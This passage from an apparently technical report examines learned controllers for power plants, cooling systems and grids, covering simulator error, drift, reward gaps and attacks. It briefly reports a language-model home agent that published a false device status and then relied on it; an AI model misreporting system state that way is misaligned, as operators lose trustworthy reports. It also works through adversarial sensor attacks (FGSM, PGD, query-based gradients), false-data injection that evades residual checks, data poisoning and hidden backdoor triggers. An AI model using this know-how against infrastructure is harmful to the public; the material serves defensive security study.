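The second policy's overload rate nearly tripled with the lower line ratings. Unfamiliar conditions may explain only part of the increase, because overloads are harder for any controller to avoid when every line can carry less. Training another policy on the lower ratings would show how much of the increase came from unfamiliarity.

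Other changes are gradual, and engineers call the resulting loss of accuracy "drift". *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports several such changes at a university campus and a mixed-use building where a learned controller ran the cooling plants. Over months and years, dirt and mineral scale build up on a plant's heat exchangers and reduce its efficiency, which recovers as soon as someone cleans them. Temperature sensors also gradually lost calibration, and recalibrating them shifted the readings abruptly.

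A repair can therefore disturb a controller as much as the wear did. The cooling controller had learned to correct for some miscalibrated sensors, and such a correction becomes an error once a technician fixes the sensor. Luo and colleagues retrained the model every day, which limits how long such an error lasts. However, a model retrained on data from a failing sensor may adapt to the failure. Drift often appears as a slow loss of the savings that justified the controller, with no single event to investigate.

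### What the simulator gets wrong

Drift degrades a controller that worked well at first, whereas a controller trained in a faulty simulator may perform poorly from its first day. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, similarly distinguishes between a simulator that is inaccurate from the start and one that becomes inaccurate because the machine changes.

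Training tends to favour settings whose performance the simulator overestimates, which is why Zhan and colleagues filtered DeepThermal's simulated data. Even small random errors are enough to cause this. If 1,000 boiler settings are all exactly as efficient as the present one, and the simulator's predictions for them have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the highest prediction will typically be about 0.32 points too high. Training would pick that setting for its predicted gain, but using it would not make the plant more efficient.

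A model can also predict well and still be useless for control. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from the rule-based controller that normally ran the cooling plant, and many of its settings had never changed. Their neural network learned to predict the plant's energy use from the other measurements, and its predictions often did not depend on the settings. Its error on the records was low, but its predictions did not distinguish good settings from bad ones. The team caught the problem by changing one input at a time, such as moving a water-temperature setpoint half a degree Fahrenheit, and checking whether the prediction changed as engineers expected.

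Tests on physical machines give some idea of how much performance a learned controller can lose outside the simulator. *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) compared 100 trials in a simulator with 100 on a real hydraulic arm. The learned policies succeeded less often on the real arm when the task demanded high precision, and one of them sometimes sent commands that did not move the arm. The best policy still succeeded almost every time at a looser tolerance. iCEM, which plans by trying out candidate moves instead of following a trained policy, lost the most performance, so simulator error also affects methods other than reinforcement learning. The result was worse in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), where an agent trained in simulation failed to transfer effectively to another physical test platform. Neither machine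 is a power plant, and a boiler is probably harder to simulate than a hydraulic arm.

### What the reward leaves out

The cost-only policy in the table achieved much of its apparent saving by breaking limits that its reward ignored. It ran the grid for £1.58 million a day, compared with £2.89 million for a simple rule that starts the cheapest generators first, but it overloaded lines at a rate of 36% and ran short of reserve at a rate of 7%. Adding penalties eliminated the reserve shortfalls and most of the overloads, but more than doubled the cost.

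The obvious remedy, writing down everything that matters, is hard to carry out. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but could not list all such situations in advance. After many discussions, the team had 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the plant's measurements. Some combinations of the action limits left no permitted action, so the engineers had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary.

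Even a complete list of goals doesn't settle how much of one goal the controller may give up for another. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested language-model agents that managed simulated homes through a power cut. They scored both the battery charge and the supply to critical devices, then used an automatic method to improve the agents' instructions. One agent ended with more charge, 28% instead of 20%, but met only 62% of critical demand, down from 84%. Five other models made the same kind of trade-off. These agents follow written instructions, so they are only an analogy for a trained policy, but any automatic improvement can shift the balance between goals if nobody has fixed it.

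An error in the reward is hard to see during training because the score keeps rising. People usually find the error by checking a measurement that the score leaves out, such as a pipe's temperature or how many times a valve moves in an hour.

### Why a limit on the average is not enough

A limit on average violations, like the one in DeepThermal's training, leaves room for serious breaches of a physical limit.

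Take a line rated at 500 MW. Let the cost of each step be the number of megawatts above the rating, or zero if the flow is within it, and let training require an average cost of no more than 2 MW. Over 1,000 five-minute steps, or about three and a half days, the policy keeps the line within its rating for 990 steps and runs it at 600 MW for the other ten. The average cost is

(990 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 1,000 = 1 MW

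The policy used only half its allowance, yet it overloaded the line by 20% in 1% of the steps. If those ten steps are consecutive, the overload lasts 50 minutes. Under the L2RPN competition's rules, which allow three overloaded steps, the line would trip well before the 50 minutes were up.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. If a share *q* of the steps each exceed the rating by at least *x*, those steps alone raise the average to at least *qx*. An average limit of *l* therefore guarantees only that

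*q* ≤ *l* / *x*

With *l* at 2 MW, the line could be 100 MW over its rating 2% of the time, or 500 MW over 0.4% of the time. A smaller *l* makes violations rarer but still allows a very large one if it is brief enough. Setting *l* to zero would rule out overloads in the simulated conditions, but training may not reach zero, and the real grid may differ from the simulated one.

The limit is weaker still if the cost is the flow minus the rating, because spare capacity then counts as a negative cost and cancels out overloads. A line that carries 450 MW for 900 steps and 800 MW for 100 steps averages 485 MW, which is below its rating. Training also averages over many simulated runs, so 99 quiet weeks can offset one disastrous week. Some researchers limit the worst few percent of outcomes instead of the mean. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that this is still calculated over whole runs,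 which can leave particular states unsafe.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls these limits cumulative and distinguishes them from instantaneous limits, which must hold at every step. It says most limits in a power system have to be instantaneous, although operators may tolerate a brief excess of voltage or line loading. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for learned grid controllers, also says instantaneous limits describe grid safety better, but notes that cumulative ones are often easier to fit into training. An average limit is reasonable for quantities such as battery wear, where the total matters. Furnace pressure can burst a wall in seconds, so engineers need a separate check on each action.

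### Emergencies missing from the data

A plant that records its state every 30 seconds collects about a million records a year, and a ten-minute emergency contributes 20 of them. Training that averages over all the records gives those 20 almost no weight. The protection system may also have tripped the machine partway through, so the records show how the emergency began but not which actions would have brought the plant back under control. CISA lists the difficulty of capturing such safety-related cases as one of the problems with industrial data.

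A simulator can supply more emergencies, but only of the kinds its developers thought of. The L2RPN opponent, for example, disconnects lines from a fixed list. Grid planners had not prepared for a sudden loss of demand like that of July 2024, so a simulator built on their assumptions would probably have omitted one.

RAND, a US research organisation, warns in an account of its research on AI and the grid that AI could make erratic decisions in disasters that are poorly represented in its training data. The warning is plausible, although the account gives no actual case. A neural network always produces some action, and an operator who sees a damper setting of 43% cannot tell from it whether the network was trained on many similar situations or none.

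### Late and missing measurements

According to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), most simulators assume that actions take effect at once, but real mechanical parts add delays. Measurements can also arrive late. Suppose a policy has learned to correct any error in steam temperature in one step, but in the plant its readings are one step old. When the steam is 4 °C too hot, the policy correctly cools it by 4 °C. The next reading still shows the old temperature, so the policy cools the steam by another 4 °C, leaving it 4 °C too cold. When the low readings arrive, it overcorrects the other way. The temperature keeps swinging between 4 °C too hot and 4 °C too cold, although each action would have been correct if the reading had been current.

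A PID loop can oscillate for the same reason, and engineers correct this by reducing its gains. With a learned policy, they may have to add the delay to the simulator and retrain.

The policy's computing time adds to the delay. Luo and colleagues' controller acted every five minutes and had to choose an action within one minute of receiving its measurements, so the team had to reduce the number of actions the controller considered. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, and that running them in the cloud can add delay.

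A missing measurement is harder to notice if the software fills the gap with the last known value, because the policy then receives a steady reading while the real quantity changes. One of the agents that Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested published a false "online" status itself, for a smart plug that had not reconnected after the power cut. It later treated that status as proof that the plug was working.

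Random errors may do less harm. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) reports on a learned agent that switched lines on a simulated 14-node grid while its inputs were randomly disturbed. With the disturbance set at 20%, the grid survived about 95% as long as it did without any. This result is encouraging for ordinary sensor noise, but a delay or a frozen reading is a consistent error, which the next measurement may not correct.

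### Several controllers on one grid

Controllers that work well separately can interfere with each other. If a line is overloaded by 40 MW and two controllers each move 40 MW off it, they move twice as much as needed and may overload another line. Each then reacts to the new problem.

Conflicting goals can also cause harm. Pan and colleagues trained bidding controllers for five simulated generating companies and rewarded each one for its own profit. Together the companies made £395,000 a day, compared with £6,900 when they all bid at cost. Bids so far above cost raise the price of electricity, although no equipment failed.

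Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, studied what happens as more operators adopt AI. In their simulated grid, some operators choose how much power to generate, and others, called load aggregators, choose how much demand to serve. In simplified form, the score for the whole system is

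benefit of consumption − cost of generation − *λ* × |demand + losses − supply|

where *λ* sets the penalty for a mismatch between supply and demand. At each iteration the simulation picks one operator at random, which may change its action unless a communication fault has cut it off. The operator usually picks the action with the best payoff for itself, but now and then it picks a poor one.

The researchers gave the AI operators one of four advantages at a time: a wider range of actions, more frequent actions, less frequent loss of communication, or a more reliable choice of the best action. For each advantage, they tested seven levels of adoption, from one AI operator of each type to twelve, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 iterations at each level.

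Only the wider range of actions caused a decline. With a few adopters, the score rose to nearly zero, the best level the system reached, and stayed there. As the number of adopters grew, more runs fell to about −4.5 million and did not recover. Operators without AI could only choose actions close to their current one, so their mistakes were small and the next operator could offset them. An operator with AI could make a very large mistake, and the next operator might be of the wrong type to correct it, have too narrow a range of actions, or make another mistake.

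When the researchers also restricted the AI operators to nearby actions, the score settled at about −970,000, much better than in the collapse but well short of the best result. This suggests that limiting the size of each change trades some performance for stability.

This is weak evidence about real grids. The "AI" in these simulations is a rule for choosing actions and has learned nothing from data. Tapia and colleagues adapted an earlier model in which every operator could choose from the full range of actions. The score in their replication of that model fell to the same low level, so the decline seems to come from large, occasionally bad choices by any operator. They also could not fully reproduce the earlier model's published results. They do not say what share of runs declined, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the fast, stable result came from three or six adopters of each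 type. The model leaves out line overloads and cascading failures, so a fall in the score does not represent a blackout. Tapia and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and present the work as exploratory. RAND's popular account omits the limits and mentions "thousands of simulations", but the finding about a wider range of actions rests on 350 runs.

### The record in service

In the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues' learned controller alternated daily with the existing rule-based controller for three months at each site. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Both controllers sometimes broke the limits on measured quantities, at comparable rates, partly because the team had set some limits too tightly for either to meet. These results come from the system's developers, and overheating a shopping centre is much less serious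 than damaging a boiler. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the trials as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

The coal-plant deployments involve more hazardous equipment, but the published accounts mostly report savings and give less information about failures. None describes an accident or blackout caused by a learned controller. This is poor evidence that no such event has happened, because developers and vendors wrote most of the accounts. A proper count would need incident databases, regulators' reports and blackout inquiries.

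Conventional controllers share many of these weaknesses. A PID loop tuned at full load may respond badly at low load, and model predictive control inherits any error in its model. The data centres that disconnected from the grid in July 2024 were following conventional protection settings. The main advantage of conventional controllers is that their behaviour is easier to predict. Engineers can calculate how a PID loop will respond to a reading it has never received. With a large neural network, they can test many such readings but will usually have to guess how it will respond to those in between.

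A human operator facing unfamiliar coal can look at the flame, phone the fuel yard or decide that a sensor must be wrong. A learned policy can do these things only if someone has built them in. But people are slow, and may misread an event that their training never covered. Neither the cooling trials nor DeepThermal's tested a learned controller against human operators in an emergency, so they don't show which would do better.

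## Attacks that falsify what the controller measures

Random sensor errors did little harm to the line-switching agent described earlier. Errors chosen by an attacker are more dangerous because they can all push the controller's decision in the same direction. These errors are called adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a model's inputs chosen to make its output wrong. The attacker changes only the measurements, not the controller's software.

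### An example with four voltmeters

Suppose a controller decides whether to connect a capacitor bank, which raises the voltage, on a local power line. It reads four voltages in per unit, a scale on which 1.00 is the nominal value. Meters *a*₁ and *a*₂ are near the substation, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are near the far end. A large drop in voltage along the line means heavy demand, and training has produced this score:

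*q* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂) − (*b*₁ + *b*₂) − 0.09

The controller connects the bank if *q* is above zero. The true voltages are 1.02, 1.01, 0.96 and 0.95, so *q* = 2.03 − 1.91 − 0.09 = 0.03, and the controller connects the bank. This is the right choice because a common voltage limit is 5% either side of nominal, and the last meter's reading is already at the bottom of that range.

An attacker who wants the bank left off should make the first two readings too low and the last two too high. An error of *e* in each reading lowers *q* by 4*e*, so the decision changes once *e* passes 0.03 / 4 = 0.0075, or 0.75% of nominal. For any linear score with weights *w*,

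smallest error that changes the choice = |*q*| / (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … )

if the attacker can alter every reading by the same amount.

The example sets the sensors' tolerance at 1%, which *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) uses as the standard deviation of ordinary measurement error in simulated grids. Each false reading is off by less than 1%. Ordinary errors of this size would also change the decision about one time in fifteen, but they usually cancel in part, while the attacker's never do.

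The difference between the effects of coordinated and random errors grows with the number of inputs. If a score gives equal weight to 100 readings, coordinated errors shift it 100 times as far as a single error does, while independent random errors typically shift it about 10 times as far. A controller can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses errors of the same size.

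An attacker can also push a conventional controller across a threshold, but the engineer who set the threshold knows where it is. A neural network may switch from one action to another at a great many points, and nobody has a list of them.

### Why ordinary tests miss the weak points

Tests on ordinary data mostly measure average error, which can be tiny even if the model is badly wrong on a few inputs. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, trained a network to predict voltages and power flows on a grid of 14 buses, or nodes. Its mean squared error was 0.0003 on 48,600 training examples. Parker then used an optimization program to search for inputs where the network failed. The program found 87, and the error averaged 0.7 over them.

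In one of these cases, changing the voltage at a single bus by 0.04 per unit led the network to predict an acceptable value of at least 0.94 at another bus, when the true value was 0.90 or less. These inputs are real operating conditions, so the network can misjudge them even when every sensor is accurate, but an attacker who falsifies readings exploits the same kind of weakness. Random testing is a poor way to find it. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that random sampling failed to uncover the worst limit violations of networks that choose generators' settings.

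### How an attacker finds the worst error

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five things that an attacker can target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. For an attack on observations, the problem is to find the false additions *η* that

maximise *D*(*s* + *η*), with |*η*ᵢ| ≤ *δ* for every reading *i*

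Here *s* is the list of true readings, *D* is the attacker's measure of damage, and *δ* is the largest change the attacker will make to any one reading. This limit is a rough estimate of how large a change must be for operators or their software to notice it.

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) defines the damage *D* in two ways. The first is the distance between the action the controller takes and the one it would have taken given true readings. The second is how close the grid comes to a state the attacker wants, such as an overload on a particular line.

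In the four-meter example, the weights show which way to push each reading. A neural network has no fixed weights of this kind, but its gradient ∇*D*(*s*) gives the local equivalent: how fast *D* would change if each reading rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every reading by the full limit in the harmful direction:

false readings = *s* + *δ* · sign(∇*D*(*s*))

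The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus. When the score is linear, this is the best possible attack, and it lowers two readings and raises two, as in the pattern above.

With a neural network, the harmful direction can change along the way. For instance, raising a reading by 0.04 may make the controller's choice worse, while raising it further makes the choice better again. With a limit of 0.1, FGSM goes straight past the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

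*s*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip[*s*⁽ᵏ⁾ + *α* · sign(∇*D*(*s*⁽ᵏ⁾))]

The step size is *α*, and "clip" pulls back any reading that has moved more than *δ* from its true value. In this example, PGD would turn back after overshooting and end up near 0.04. PGD needs more computation than FGSM and can still miss the worst error, because it follows the local slope and may stop at a lower peak.

Both methods need the gradient. An attacker who knows the whole network can compute it directly, which researchers call a white-box attack. An attacker with only partial knowledge, such as records of past readings and the controller's responses, can train an imitation of the controller and look for errors that fool it. The same errors sometimes fool the original, and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) recounts early experiments in which they carried over between networks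 of different designs. According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training an imitation requires at least matching pairs of observations and actions.

An attacker who knows nothing about the network's internals can estimate the gradient by trial. Chen and colleagues raise one reading by a small amount *h*, lower it by the same amount, and compare the results:

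slope for reading *i* ≈ [*D*(reading *i* raised by *h*) − *D*(reading *i* lowered by *h*)] / 2*h*

The paper describes this attack as realistic because it only requires the ability to query the controller. However, each step takes two queries per reading, or 136 for a grid with 68 measurements, and a live controller gives only one answer per control interval, based on the readings it has at that moment. In practice, the attacker would need a private copy of the controller to experiment on, which is much more access than "no knowledge" suggests.

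### The 2021 experiments

Chen and colleagues described their work as the first attempt to formalize the threat that learned control brings to grid operation, although they cite an earlier attack on a line-switching controller whose weights the attacker knew. They used two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and A2C, to train controllers that regulate voltage on 6-bus and 39-bus test grids by setting generators and batteries. They compared these with a model predictive controller that used a simplified model of the grid. The attacker could query the controllers but not inspect them, and could change the readings they received by up to 5% on a normalized scale.

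The reward was a penalty for energy losses, overloaded lines and voltage violations, so values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | 6-bus, no attack | 6-bus, random errors | 6-bus, chosen errors | 39-bus, no attack | 39-bus, random errors | 39-bus, chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
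| A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

The chosen errors hardly affected model predictive control on the small grid and did moderate harm on the larger one. Both learned controllers lost far more. The averages are noisy. PPO's −15.44 has a standard deviation of 12.5, and on the 39-bus grid PPO did better with random errors than with none. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but the losses under chosen errors on the larger grid are too large to be explained by noise.

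In a second experiment on the 6-bus grid, the researchers used false readings to push one line towards overload. The PPO controller responded by charging a battery during peak demand, and the line stayed overloaded for more than eight hours of a 24-hour test.

They also attacked a controller that switched lines in the L2RPN environment. Its average reward fell from 202 to 42 and its survival from 18 five-minute steps to 5. This is weak evidence about competent controllers, because the agent lasted only an hour and a half even without an attack. The attack worked because the agent scored its leading actions almost equally, so a very small error could change their order. This corresponds to a *q* close to zero in the four-meter example. Vulnerability can also vary between a controller's decisions. In the voltage task, for example, the attack barely changed the output of two generators.

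### Voltage control on a 123-bus feeder

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, March 2026) tested a full-knowledge attacker on a larger network. It simulated a standard 123-bus distribution feeder, the part of the grid that carries power from a substation to customers, with twenty solar installations added. In each day-long test, the controller set the solar inverters, capacitor banks, voltage-regulating transformers and batteries once an hour. Its reward penalized voltage deviation, device operation and lost power.

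The controller was a double deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each action (its *Q* value) and picks the action with the highest estimate. The attacks altered only the voltage readings, by up to 0.1, to push the controller towards the action with the lowest *Q* value. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack took 20 steps of 0.0125.

Over 50 test days, the controller with true readings had an average daily reward of −7.11 and 650 voltage violations, counting one for each hour that a bus was more than 5% from nominal. Under FGSM, the reward fell to −23.34 and violations rose to 3,000. Under PGD, the reward fell less, to −19.96, but violations rose to 5,437.

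Chung and Zhang attribute the difference to how the two methods search. FGSM moved 92% of the altered readings to the limit in a single step. PGD left more than half of them short of it and kept refining the changes until the controller chose actions that were much worse by its own estimate, *Q*. The average drop in *Q* was 1.88 under PGD and 0.93 under FGSM. Chung and Zhang conclude that PGD is more effective at steering the controller towards unsafe voltages.

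This explains the extra violations, but not why the reward fell less. A likely reason is that a violation counts once however far the voltage has strayed, while the reward depends on the size of the deviation and also on switching and losses. Suppose the voltage penalty is the square of the deviation, as in the objective on which Chung and Zhang modelled their reward. One bus that is 12% low then adds a penalty of 0.12² = 0.0144, while three buses that are 6% low add a total of 3 × 0.06² = 0.0108. The first case has fewer violations but a worse reward. FGSM may have caused fewer but larger deviations, or more switching. The published totals do not separate the three penalties, so it is impossible to tell which from them.

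The *Q* values are also only the network's estimates. PGD was better at making the controller choose actions with low estimated value, which was the task the researchers gave it, but those actions are not necessarily the most harmful in practice. An operator who tested only against the attack that affected reward most would have missed the one that put the most customers outside the voltage limits.

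Chung and Zhang then trained two more controllers with attacked readings mixed into the training data, one using FGSM and the other PGD.

| Training | Reward, no attack | Reward, FGSM | Reward, PGD | Violations, FGSM | Violations, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings only | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With FGSM attacks | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
| With PGD attacks | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

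Both retrained controllers did much better under attack. The one trained against PGD had no violations under either attack method, while the one trained against FGSM still had 257 under PGD. Both also slightly outperformed the original on true readings, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the disturbed readings made the controllers explore a wider range of conditions during training.

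The zeros are encouraging, but they cover only the two attack methods used in training. A different kind of attack, or a larger limit, might expose weaknesses that these two did not. Protection also increased equipment use. The PGD-trained controller made 8.69 device changes an hour under FGSM attack and 6.24 under PGD.

### Attackers that learn

FGSM and PGD are gradient attacks that search for the worst error at one moment. An attacker can also use reinforcement learning to train a program to cause the most damage over time, and this can work where a gradient attack fails.

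*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* compares the gradient attack with the learned attacker on the 14-bus line-switching agent. The gradient attack could alter each reading by up to 10%, yet it changed fewer than two actions per 1,000 steps, and the agent kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time. The learned attacker changed 53 actions per 1,000 steps and cut both measures to below 30% of normal. Timing is probably one reason. The gradient attack tried at every step to make the agent's best action look less attractive, regardless of the consequences, while the learned attacker could wait for a moment when a wrong action would matter.

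But the learned attacker could also replace up to three readings at once with zero or a very large number. A simple range check might reject these values, so the result doesn't show how much damage well-timed small errors would do on their own.

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained attackers against a controller for two simulated wind turbines, one behind the other. The controller turns the front turbine slightly away from the wind so that its wake misses the rear one. In the worst attack on a controller trained with random sensor errors, the turbines produced 39% less power than if both had faced the wind. The attacker made the rear turbine's power output read zero and falsified other readings, and the controller ordered turns so extreme that the researchers think they would probably have broken a real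 turbine.

They also trained a series of controllers and attackers in turn, each against the latest version of the other. The best controller from this series still gained 7.9% in its worst case. But the training was unstable. Later controllers tended to do worse with true readings, and the researchers warn that repeating the training from a different random start would almost certainly give different results.

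The permitted errors were also large. The attacker could falsify the measured wind speed by up to 4 metres per second when the true speed was 6 to 7, an error that an operator with a weather forecast might notice.

### The older problem of false data

Attackers could mislead a control centre with false readings long before anyone proposed a learned controller. The centre's main defence comes from state estimation, which calculates the voltage and phase angle at every bus from more measurements than it strictly needs. In the 14-bus system that Liu and colleagues use, 68 measurements determine 27 unknowns. The software finds the state that fits the measurements best, then compares each measurement with the value that this state implies. The difference is called the residual. The usual check adds up the squares:

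*J* = Σ (residualᵢ / *σ*ᵢ)²

where *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation of meter *i*'s ordinary error. In the 14-bus system *J* is normally about 40, and the software raises an alarm above 57.

Take a substation with 100 MW coming in on one line and 60 and 40 MW leaving on two others. If an attacker changes the 60 to 80, the power no longer balances, and the residuals give the change away. If the attacker also changes the 100 to 120, everything balances again and the check passes. In general, let the measurements be *z* = *Hx* + error, where *x* is the true state and the matrix *H* describes how measurements depend on it. An attacker who adds *Hc* to the measurements gets

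*z* + *Hc* = *H*(*x* + *c*) + error

The software now calculates *x* + *c* instead of *x*, and the residuals are unchanged. This is the classical false-data injection attack. The formula is exact for a simplified, linear model of the grid. The attacker generally has to know the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

Newer versions of the attack do not need that knowledge, because they use neural networks to generate plausible readings from past data. Liu and colleagues tested three of them on 14-bus and 118-bus systems, and the usual check flagged only 1% to 5% of the false readings, about the same as its false alarm rate. They then noticed that the false readings fitted too well. A network trained to minimise its average error reproduces the predictable part of the data but smooths away the random meter errors, so *J* dropped to between 2 and 10 on the 14-bus system.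 An alarm that also sounds when *J* is unusually low caught 89% to 99% of these attacks, and 70% to 88% in further tests where the meter errors were correlated or did not follow the usual bell curve. The study did not test attackers who know about the new alarm and could try adding realistic noise.

Conventional controllers are also exposed to these attacks. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) cites studies in which false data fed to automatic generation control made the frequency unstable and tripped relays. In the older attacks, however, the error in the measurements generally has to be about as large as the disruption the attacker wants. For example, if false meter readings add 20 MW to the area control error, generators change their output by 20 MW.

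An attacker can mislead a learned controller with measurements that are almost correct. In the four-meter example, each false reading is off by 0.75 standard deviations, so together they raise *J* by at most 4 × 0.75² = 2.25 on average. *J* is normally about 40 and the alarm is set at 57, so the increase would go unnoticed. State estimation still limits the attacker because it rejects large inconsistent errors, but it was designed to protect a calculation that small errors do not disrupt. The attacker also needs to study the controller's behaviour instead of the electrical details of the grid.

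### How far the results carry over to real grids

The size of the permitted error matters most. The 0.1 limit in the 123-bus study has no stated unit. If it is in per unit, like the voltages, the attacker could make a healthy 1.00 read 0.90. That error is ten times the 1% measurement error and twice the distance from 1.00 to the voltage limit. It would probably set off the residual check unless the attacker also altered other measurements to match. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* defends its 10% limit by citing an earlier finding that state estimation cannot detect changes up to that size. Whether such changes escape detection would depend on how accurate the meters are and how consistent the false readings are with each other. The check also needs spare measurements, which a local distribution feeder may not have.

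Most of the experiments let the attacker change many readings at once. In the four-meter example, an attacker who controls only one meter has to falsify it by 0.03, or three standard deviations, which is four times the error needed with all four. An attacker might be able to change many readings from a single point. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker between the substations and the control centre who can replace all the data that passes. How an attacker could reach such a point, or obtain a copy of the controller, depends on the surrounding networks.

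None of these experiments attacked a controller on a working grid or wind farm. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, calls the gap between the standard simulated grids and real ones a significant challenge. A real network has more measurements, so an attacker has more inputs to alter, but the operator also has more ways to spot an inconsistency.

The simulations also leave out most of the equipment that would respond. In the 2021 test, a line stayed overloaded for eight hours. On a real grid, a relay with its own sensor could disconnect the line if the overload became severe, though the attacker may want that to happen. An operator might step in earlier, but only if the control-room screen showed true values, and the falsified readings may well feed the screen too. Relays help less with the voltage violations on the 123-bus feeder, because a voltage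 6% from nominal is bad for customers' equipment but may not trip them.

Some of the simplifications favour the defender. Chung and Zhang treated each hour separately in their attacks. Parker held customers' demand fixed during the search and expects that worse points exist. A test for a particular installation would keep each false reading within its meter's known error, pass the readings through the site's own state estimator and include its relays in the simulation. None of the attacks on learned controllers described here met all these conditions.

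## Attacks on training data, models and the systems around them

False measurements mislead a controller only while the attacker keeps supplying them. An attacker who alters the training data or the trained model can leave afterwards, and the controller will keep making the wrong choice. Plant records pass from a database to a training computer, the trained model then goes to the plant, and its commands travel to equipment such as valves. An attacker could interfere at any of these points, though some attacks require much more access and skill than others.

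### Poisoned records

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose a model estimates a boiler's efficiency by averaging the records for each damper setting. Setting A averages 93.5% and setting B 93.4%, each over 1,000 records. An attacker adds 3 percentage points to 50 of B's records, which raises B's average by

share of records altered × size of the change = 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points

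B now appears to reach 93.55%, so the model ranks it higher. Training a neural network to minimise average error has a similar effect where many records are alike, although the network does not take simple averages.

This attack wastes a little fuel, but poisoning could do more harm in rare conditions, where the model has few records to learn from. In the earlier example, a ten-minute emergency supplied 20 of a plant's million yearly records. Altering ten of them would corrupt half of the model's data on that emergency but only one in 100,000 records overall, so a check on the averages of the whole data set would miss the change.

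The attacker needs write access to the plant's historian database, which is typically at level 3 of the Purdue model, closer to the office network than the controllers are. Without it, an attacker could falsify live readings and wait for the historian to store them, but this is slow. DeepThermal was trained on one to two years of records, so a month of false readings would make up 4% to 8% of the data. A controller that retrains every day, like the one in the cooling trials, could learn from false readings much sooner.

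### Hidden triggers

An attacker can also poison training data so that a model behaves normally until its inputs contain a particular pattern, then takes an action the attacker chose. Researchers call this a trojan or backdoor.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. If the trigger requires three unrelated readings to fall in narrow bands at the same moment, and each reading is in its band 1% of the time, all three coincide in 0.01³, or one in a million, records. A plant that records its state every 30 seconds produces about a million records a year, so engineers who replayed a whole year of records through the model might see one strange output.

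The pattern's rarity is also a problem for the attacker, who needs it to appear. The attacker can falsify the three readings at the chosen moment, which requires access to the plant again. The attacker can also choose a pattern that arises naturally, for example in an exceptional cold spell, but then can't control the timing.

Spirito, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations*, consider a backdoor designed to survive retraining. They point to transfer learning, in which developers take an existing model and adjust it with new data. Makers of new reactors would have good reason to do this, since a reactor that has never run has no operating data. If the original model contains a backdoor, the adjustment may not remove it. Their assessment is theoretical and does not measure how often a backdoor would survive.

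### Replaced and stolen models

A trained policy is stored as a file of numbers, and an attacker who can overwrite that file does not need to poison the training data. The attacker could substitute a policy trained for the purpose, perhaps one that matches the original except under heavy load. This requires access to the computer that holds the model or to the channel used to deliver it. The change disappears if the plant retrains from scratch on clean records, but may persist if retraining starts from the altered file.

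An attacker could also change a model's hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose rather than ones learned in training. *Analysis of Control System Variants* (Spirito, 2024) presents a predictive controller designed to withstand such changes in a nuclear plant's digital models, and reports that it worked in simulation.

Attackers can also use updates to corrupt a model. Spirito and colleagues analyse a fictional plant that receives new control strategies from an outside company every quarter. They rate the skill needed to poison a model through its database, its training or a vendor's update as medium, because an attacker who has gained access could use openly available tools. A vendor's computers are a more valuable target than one plant's. Methods similar to the Utah optimizer's were running at five other generating units, and if a single supplier updated them all, one corrupted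 update could reach every unit. A digital signature would reveal whether a file had been changed after the vendor signed it, but not whether the model had been trained on poisoned data before then.

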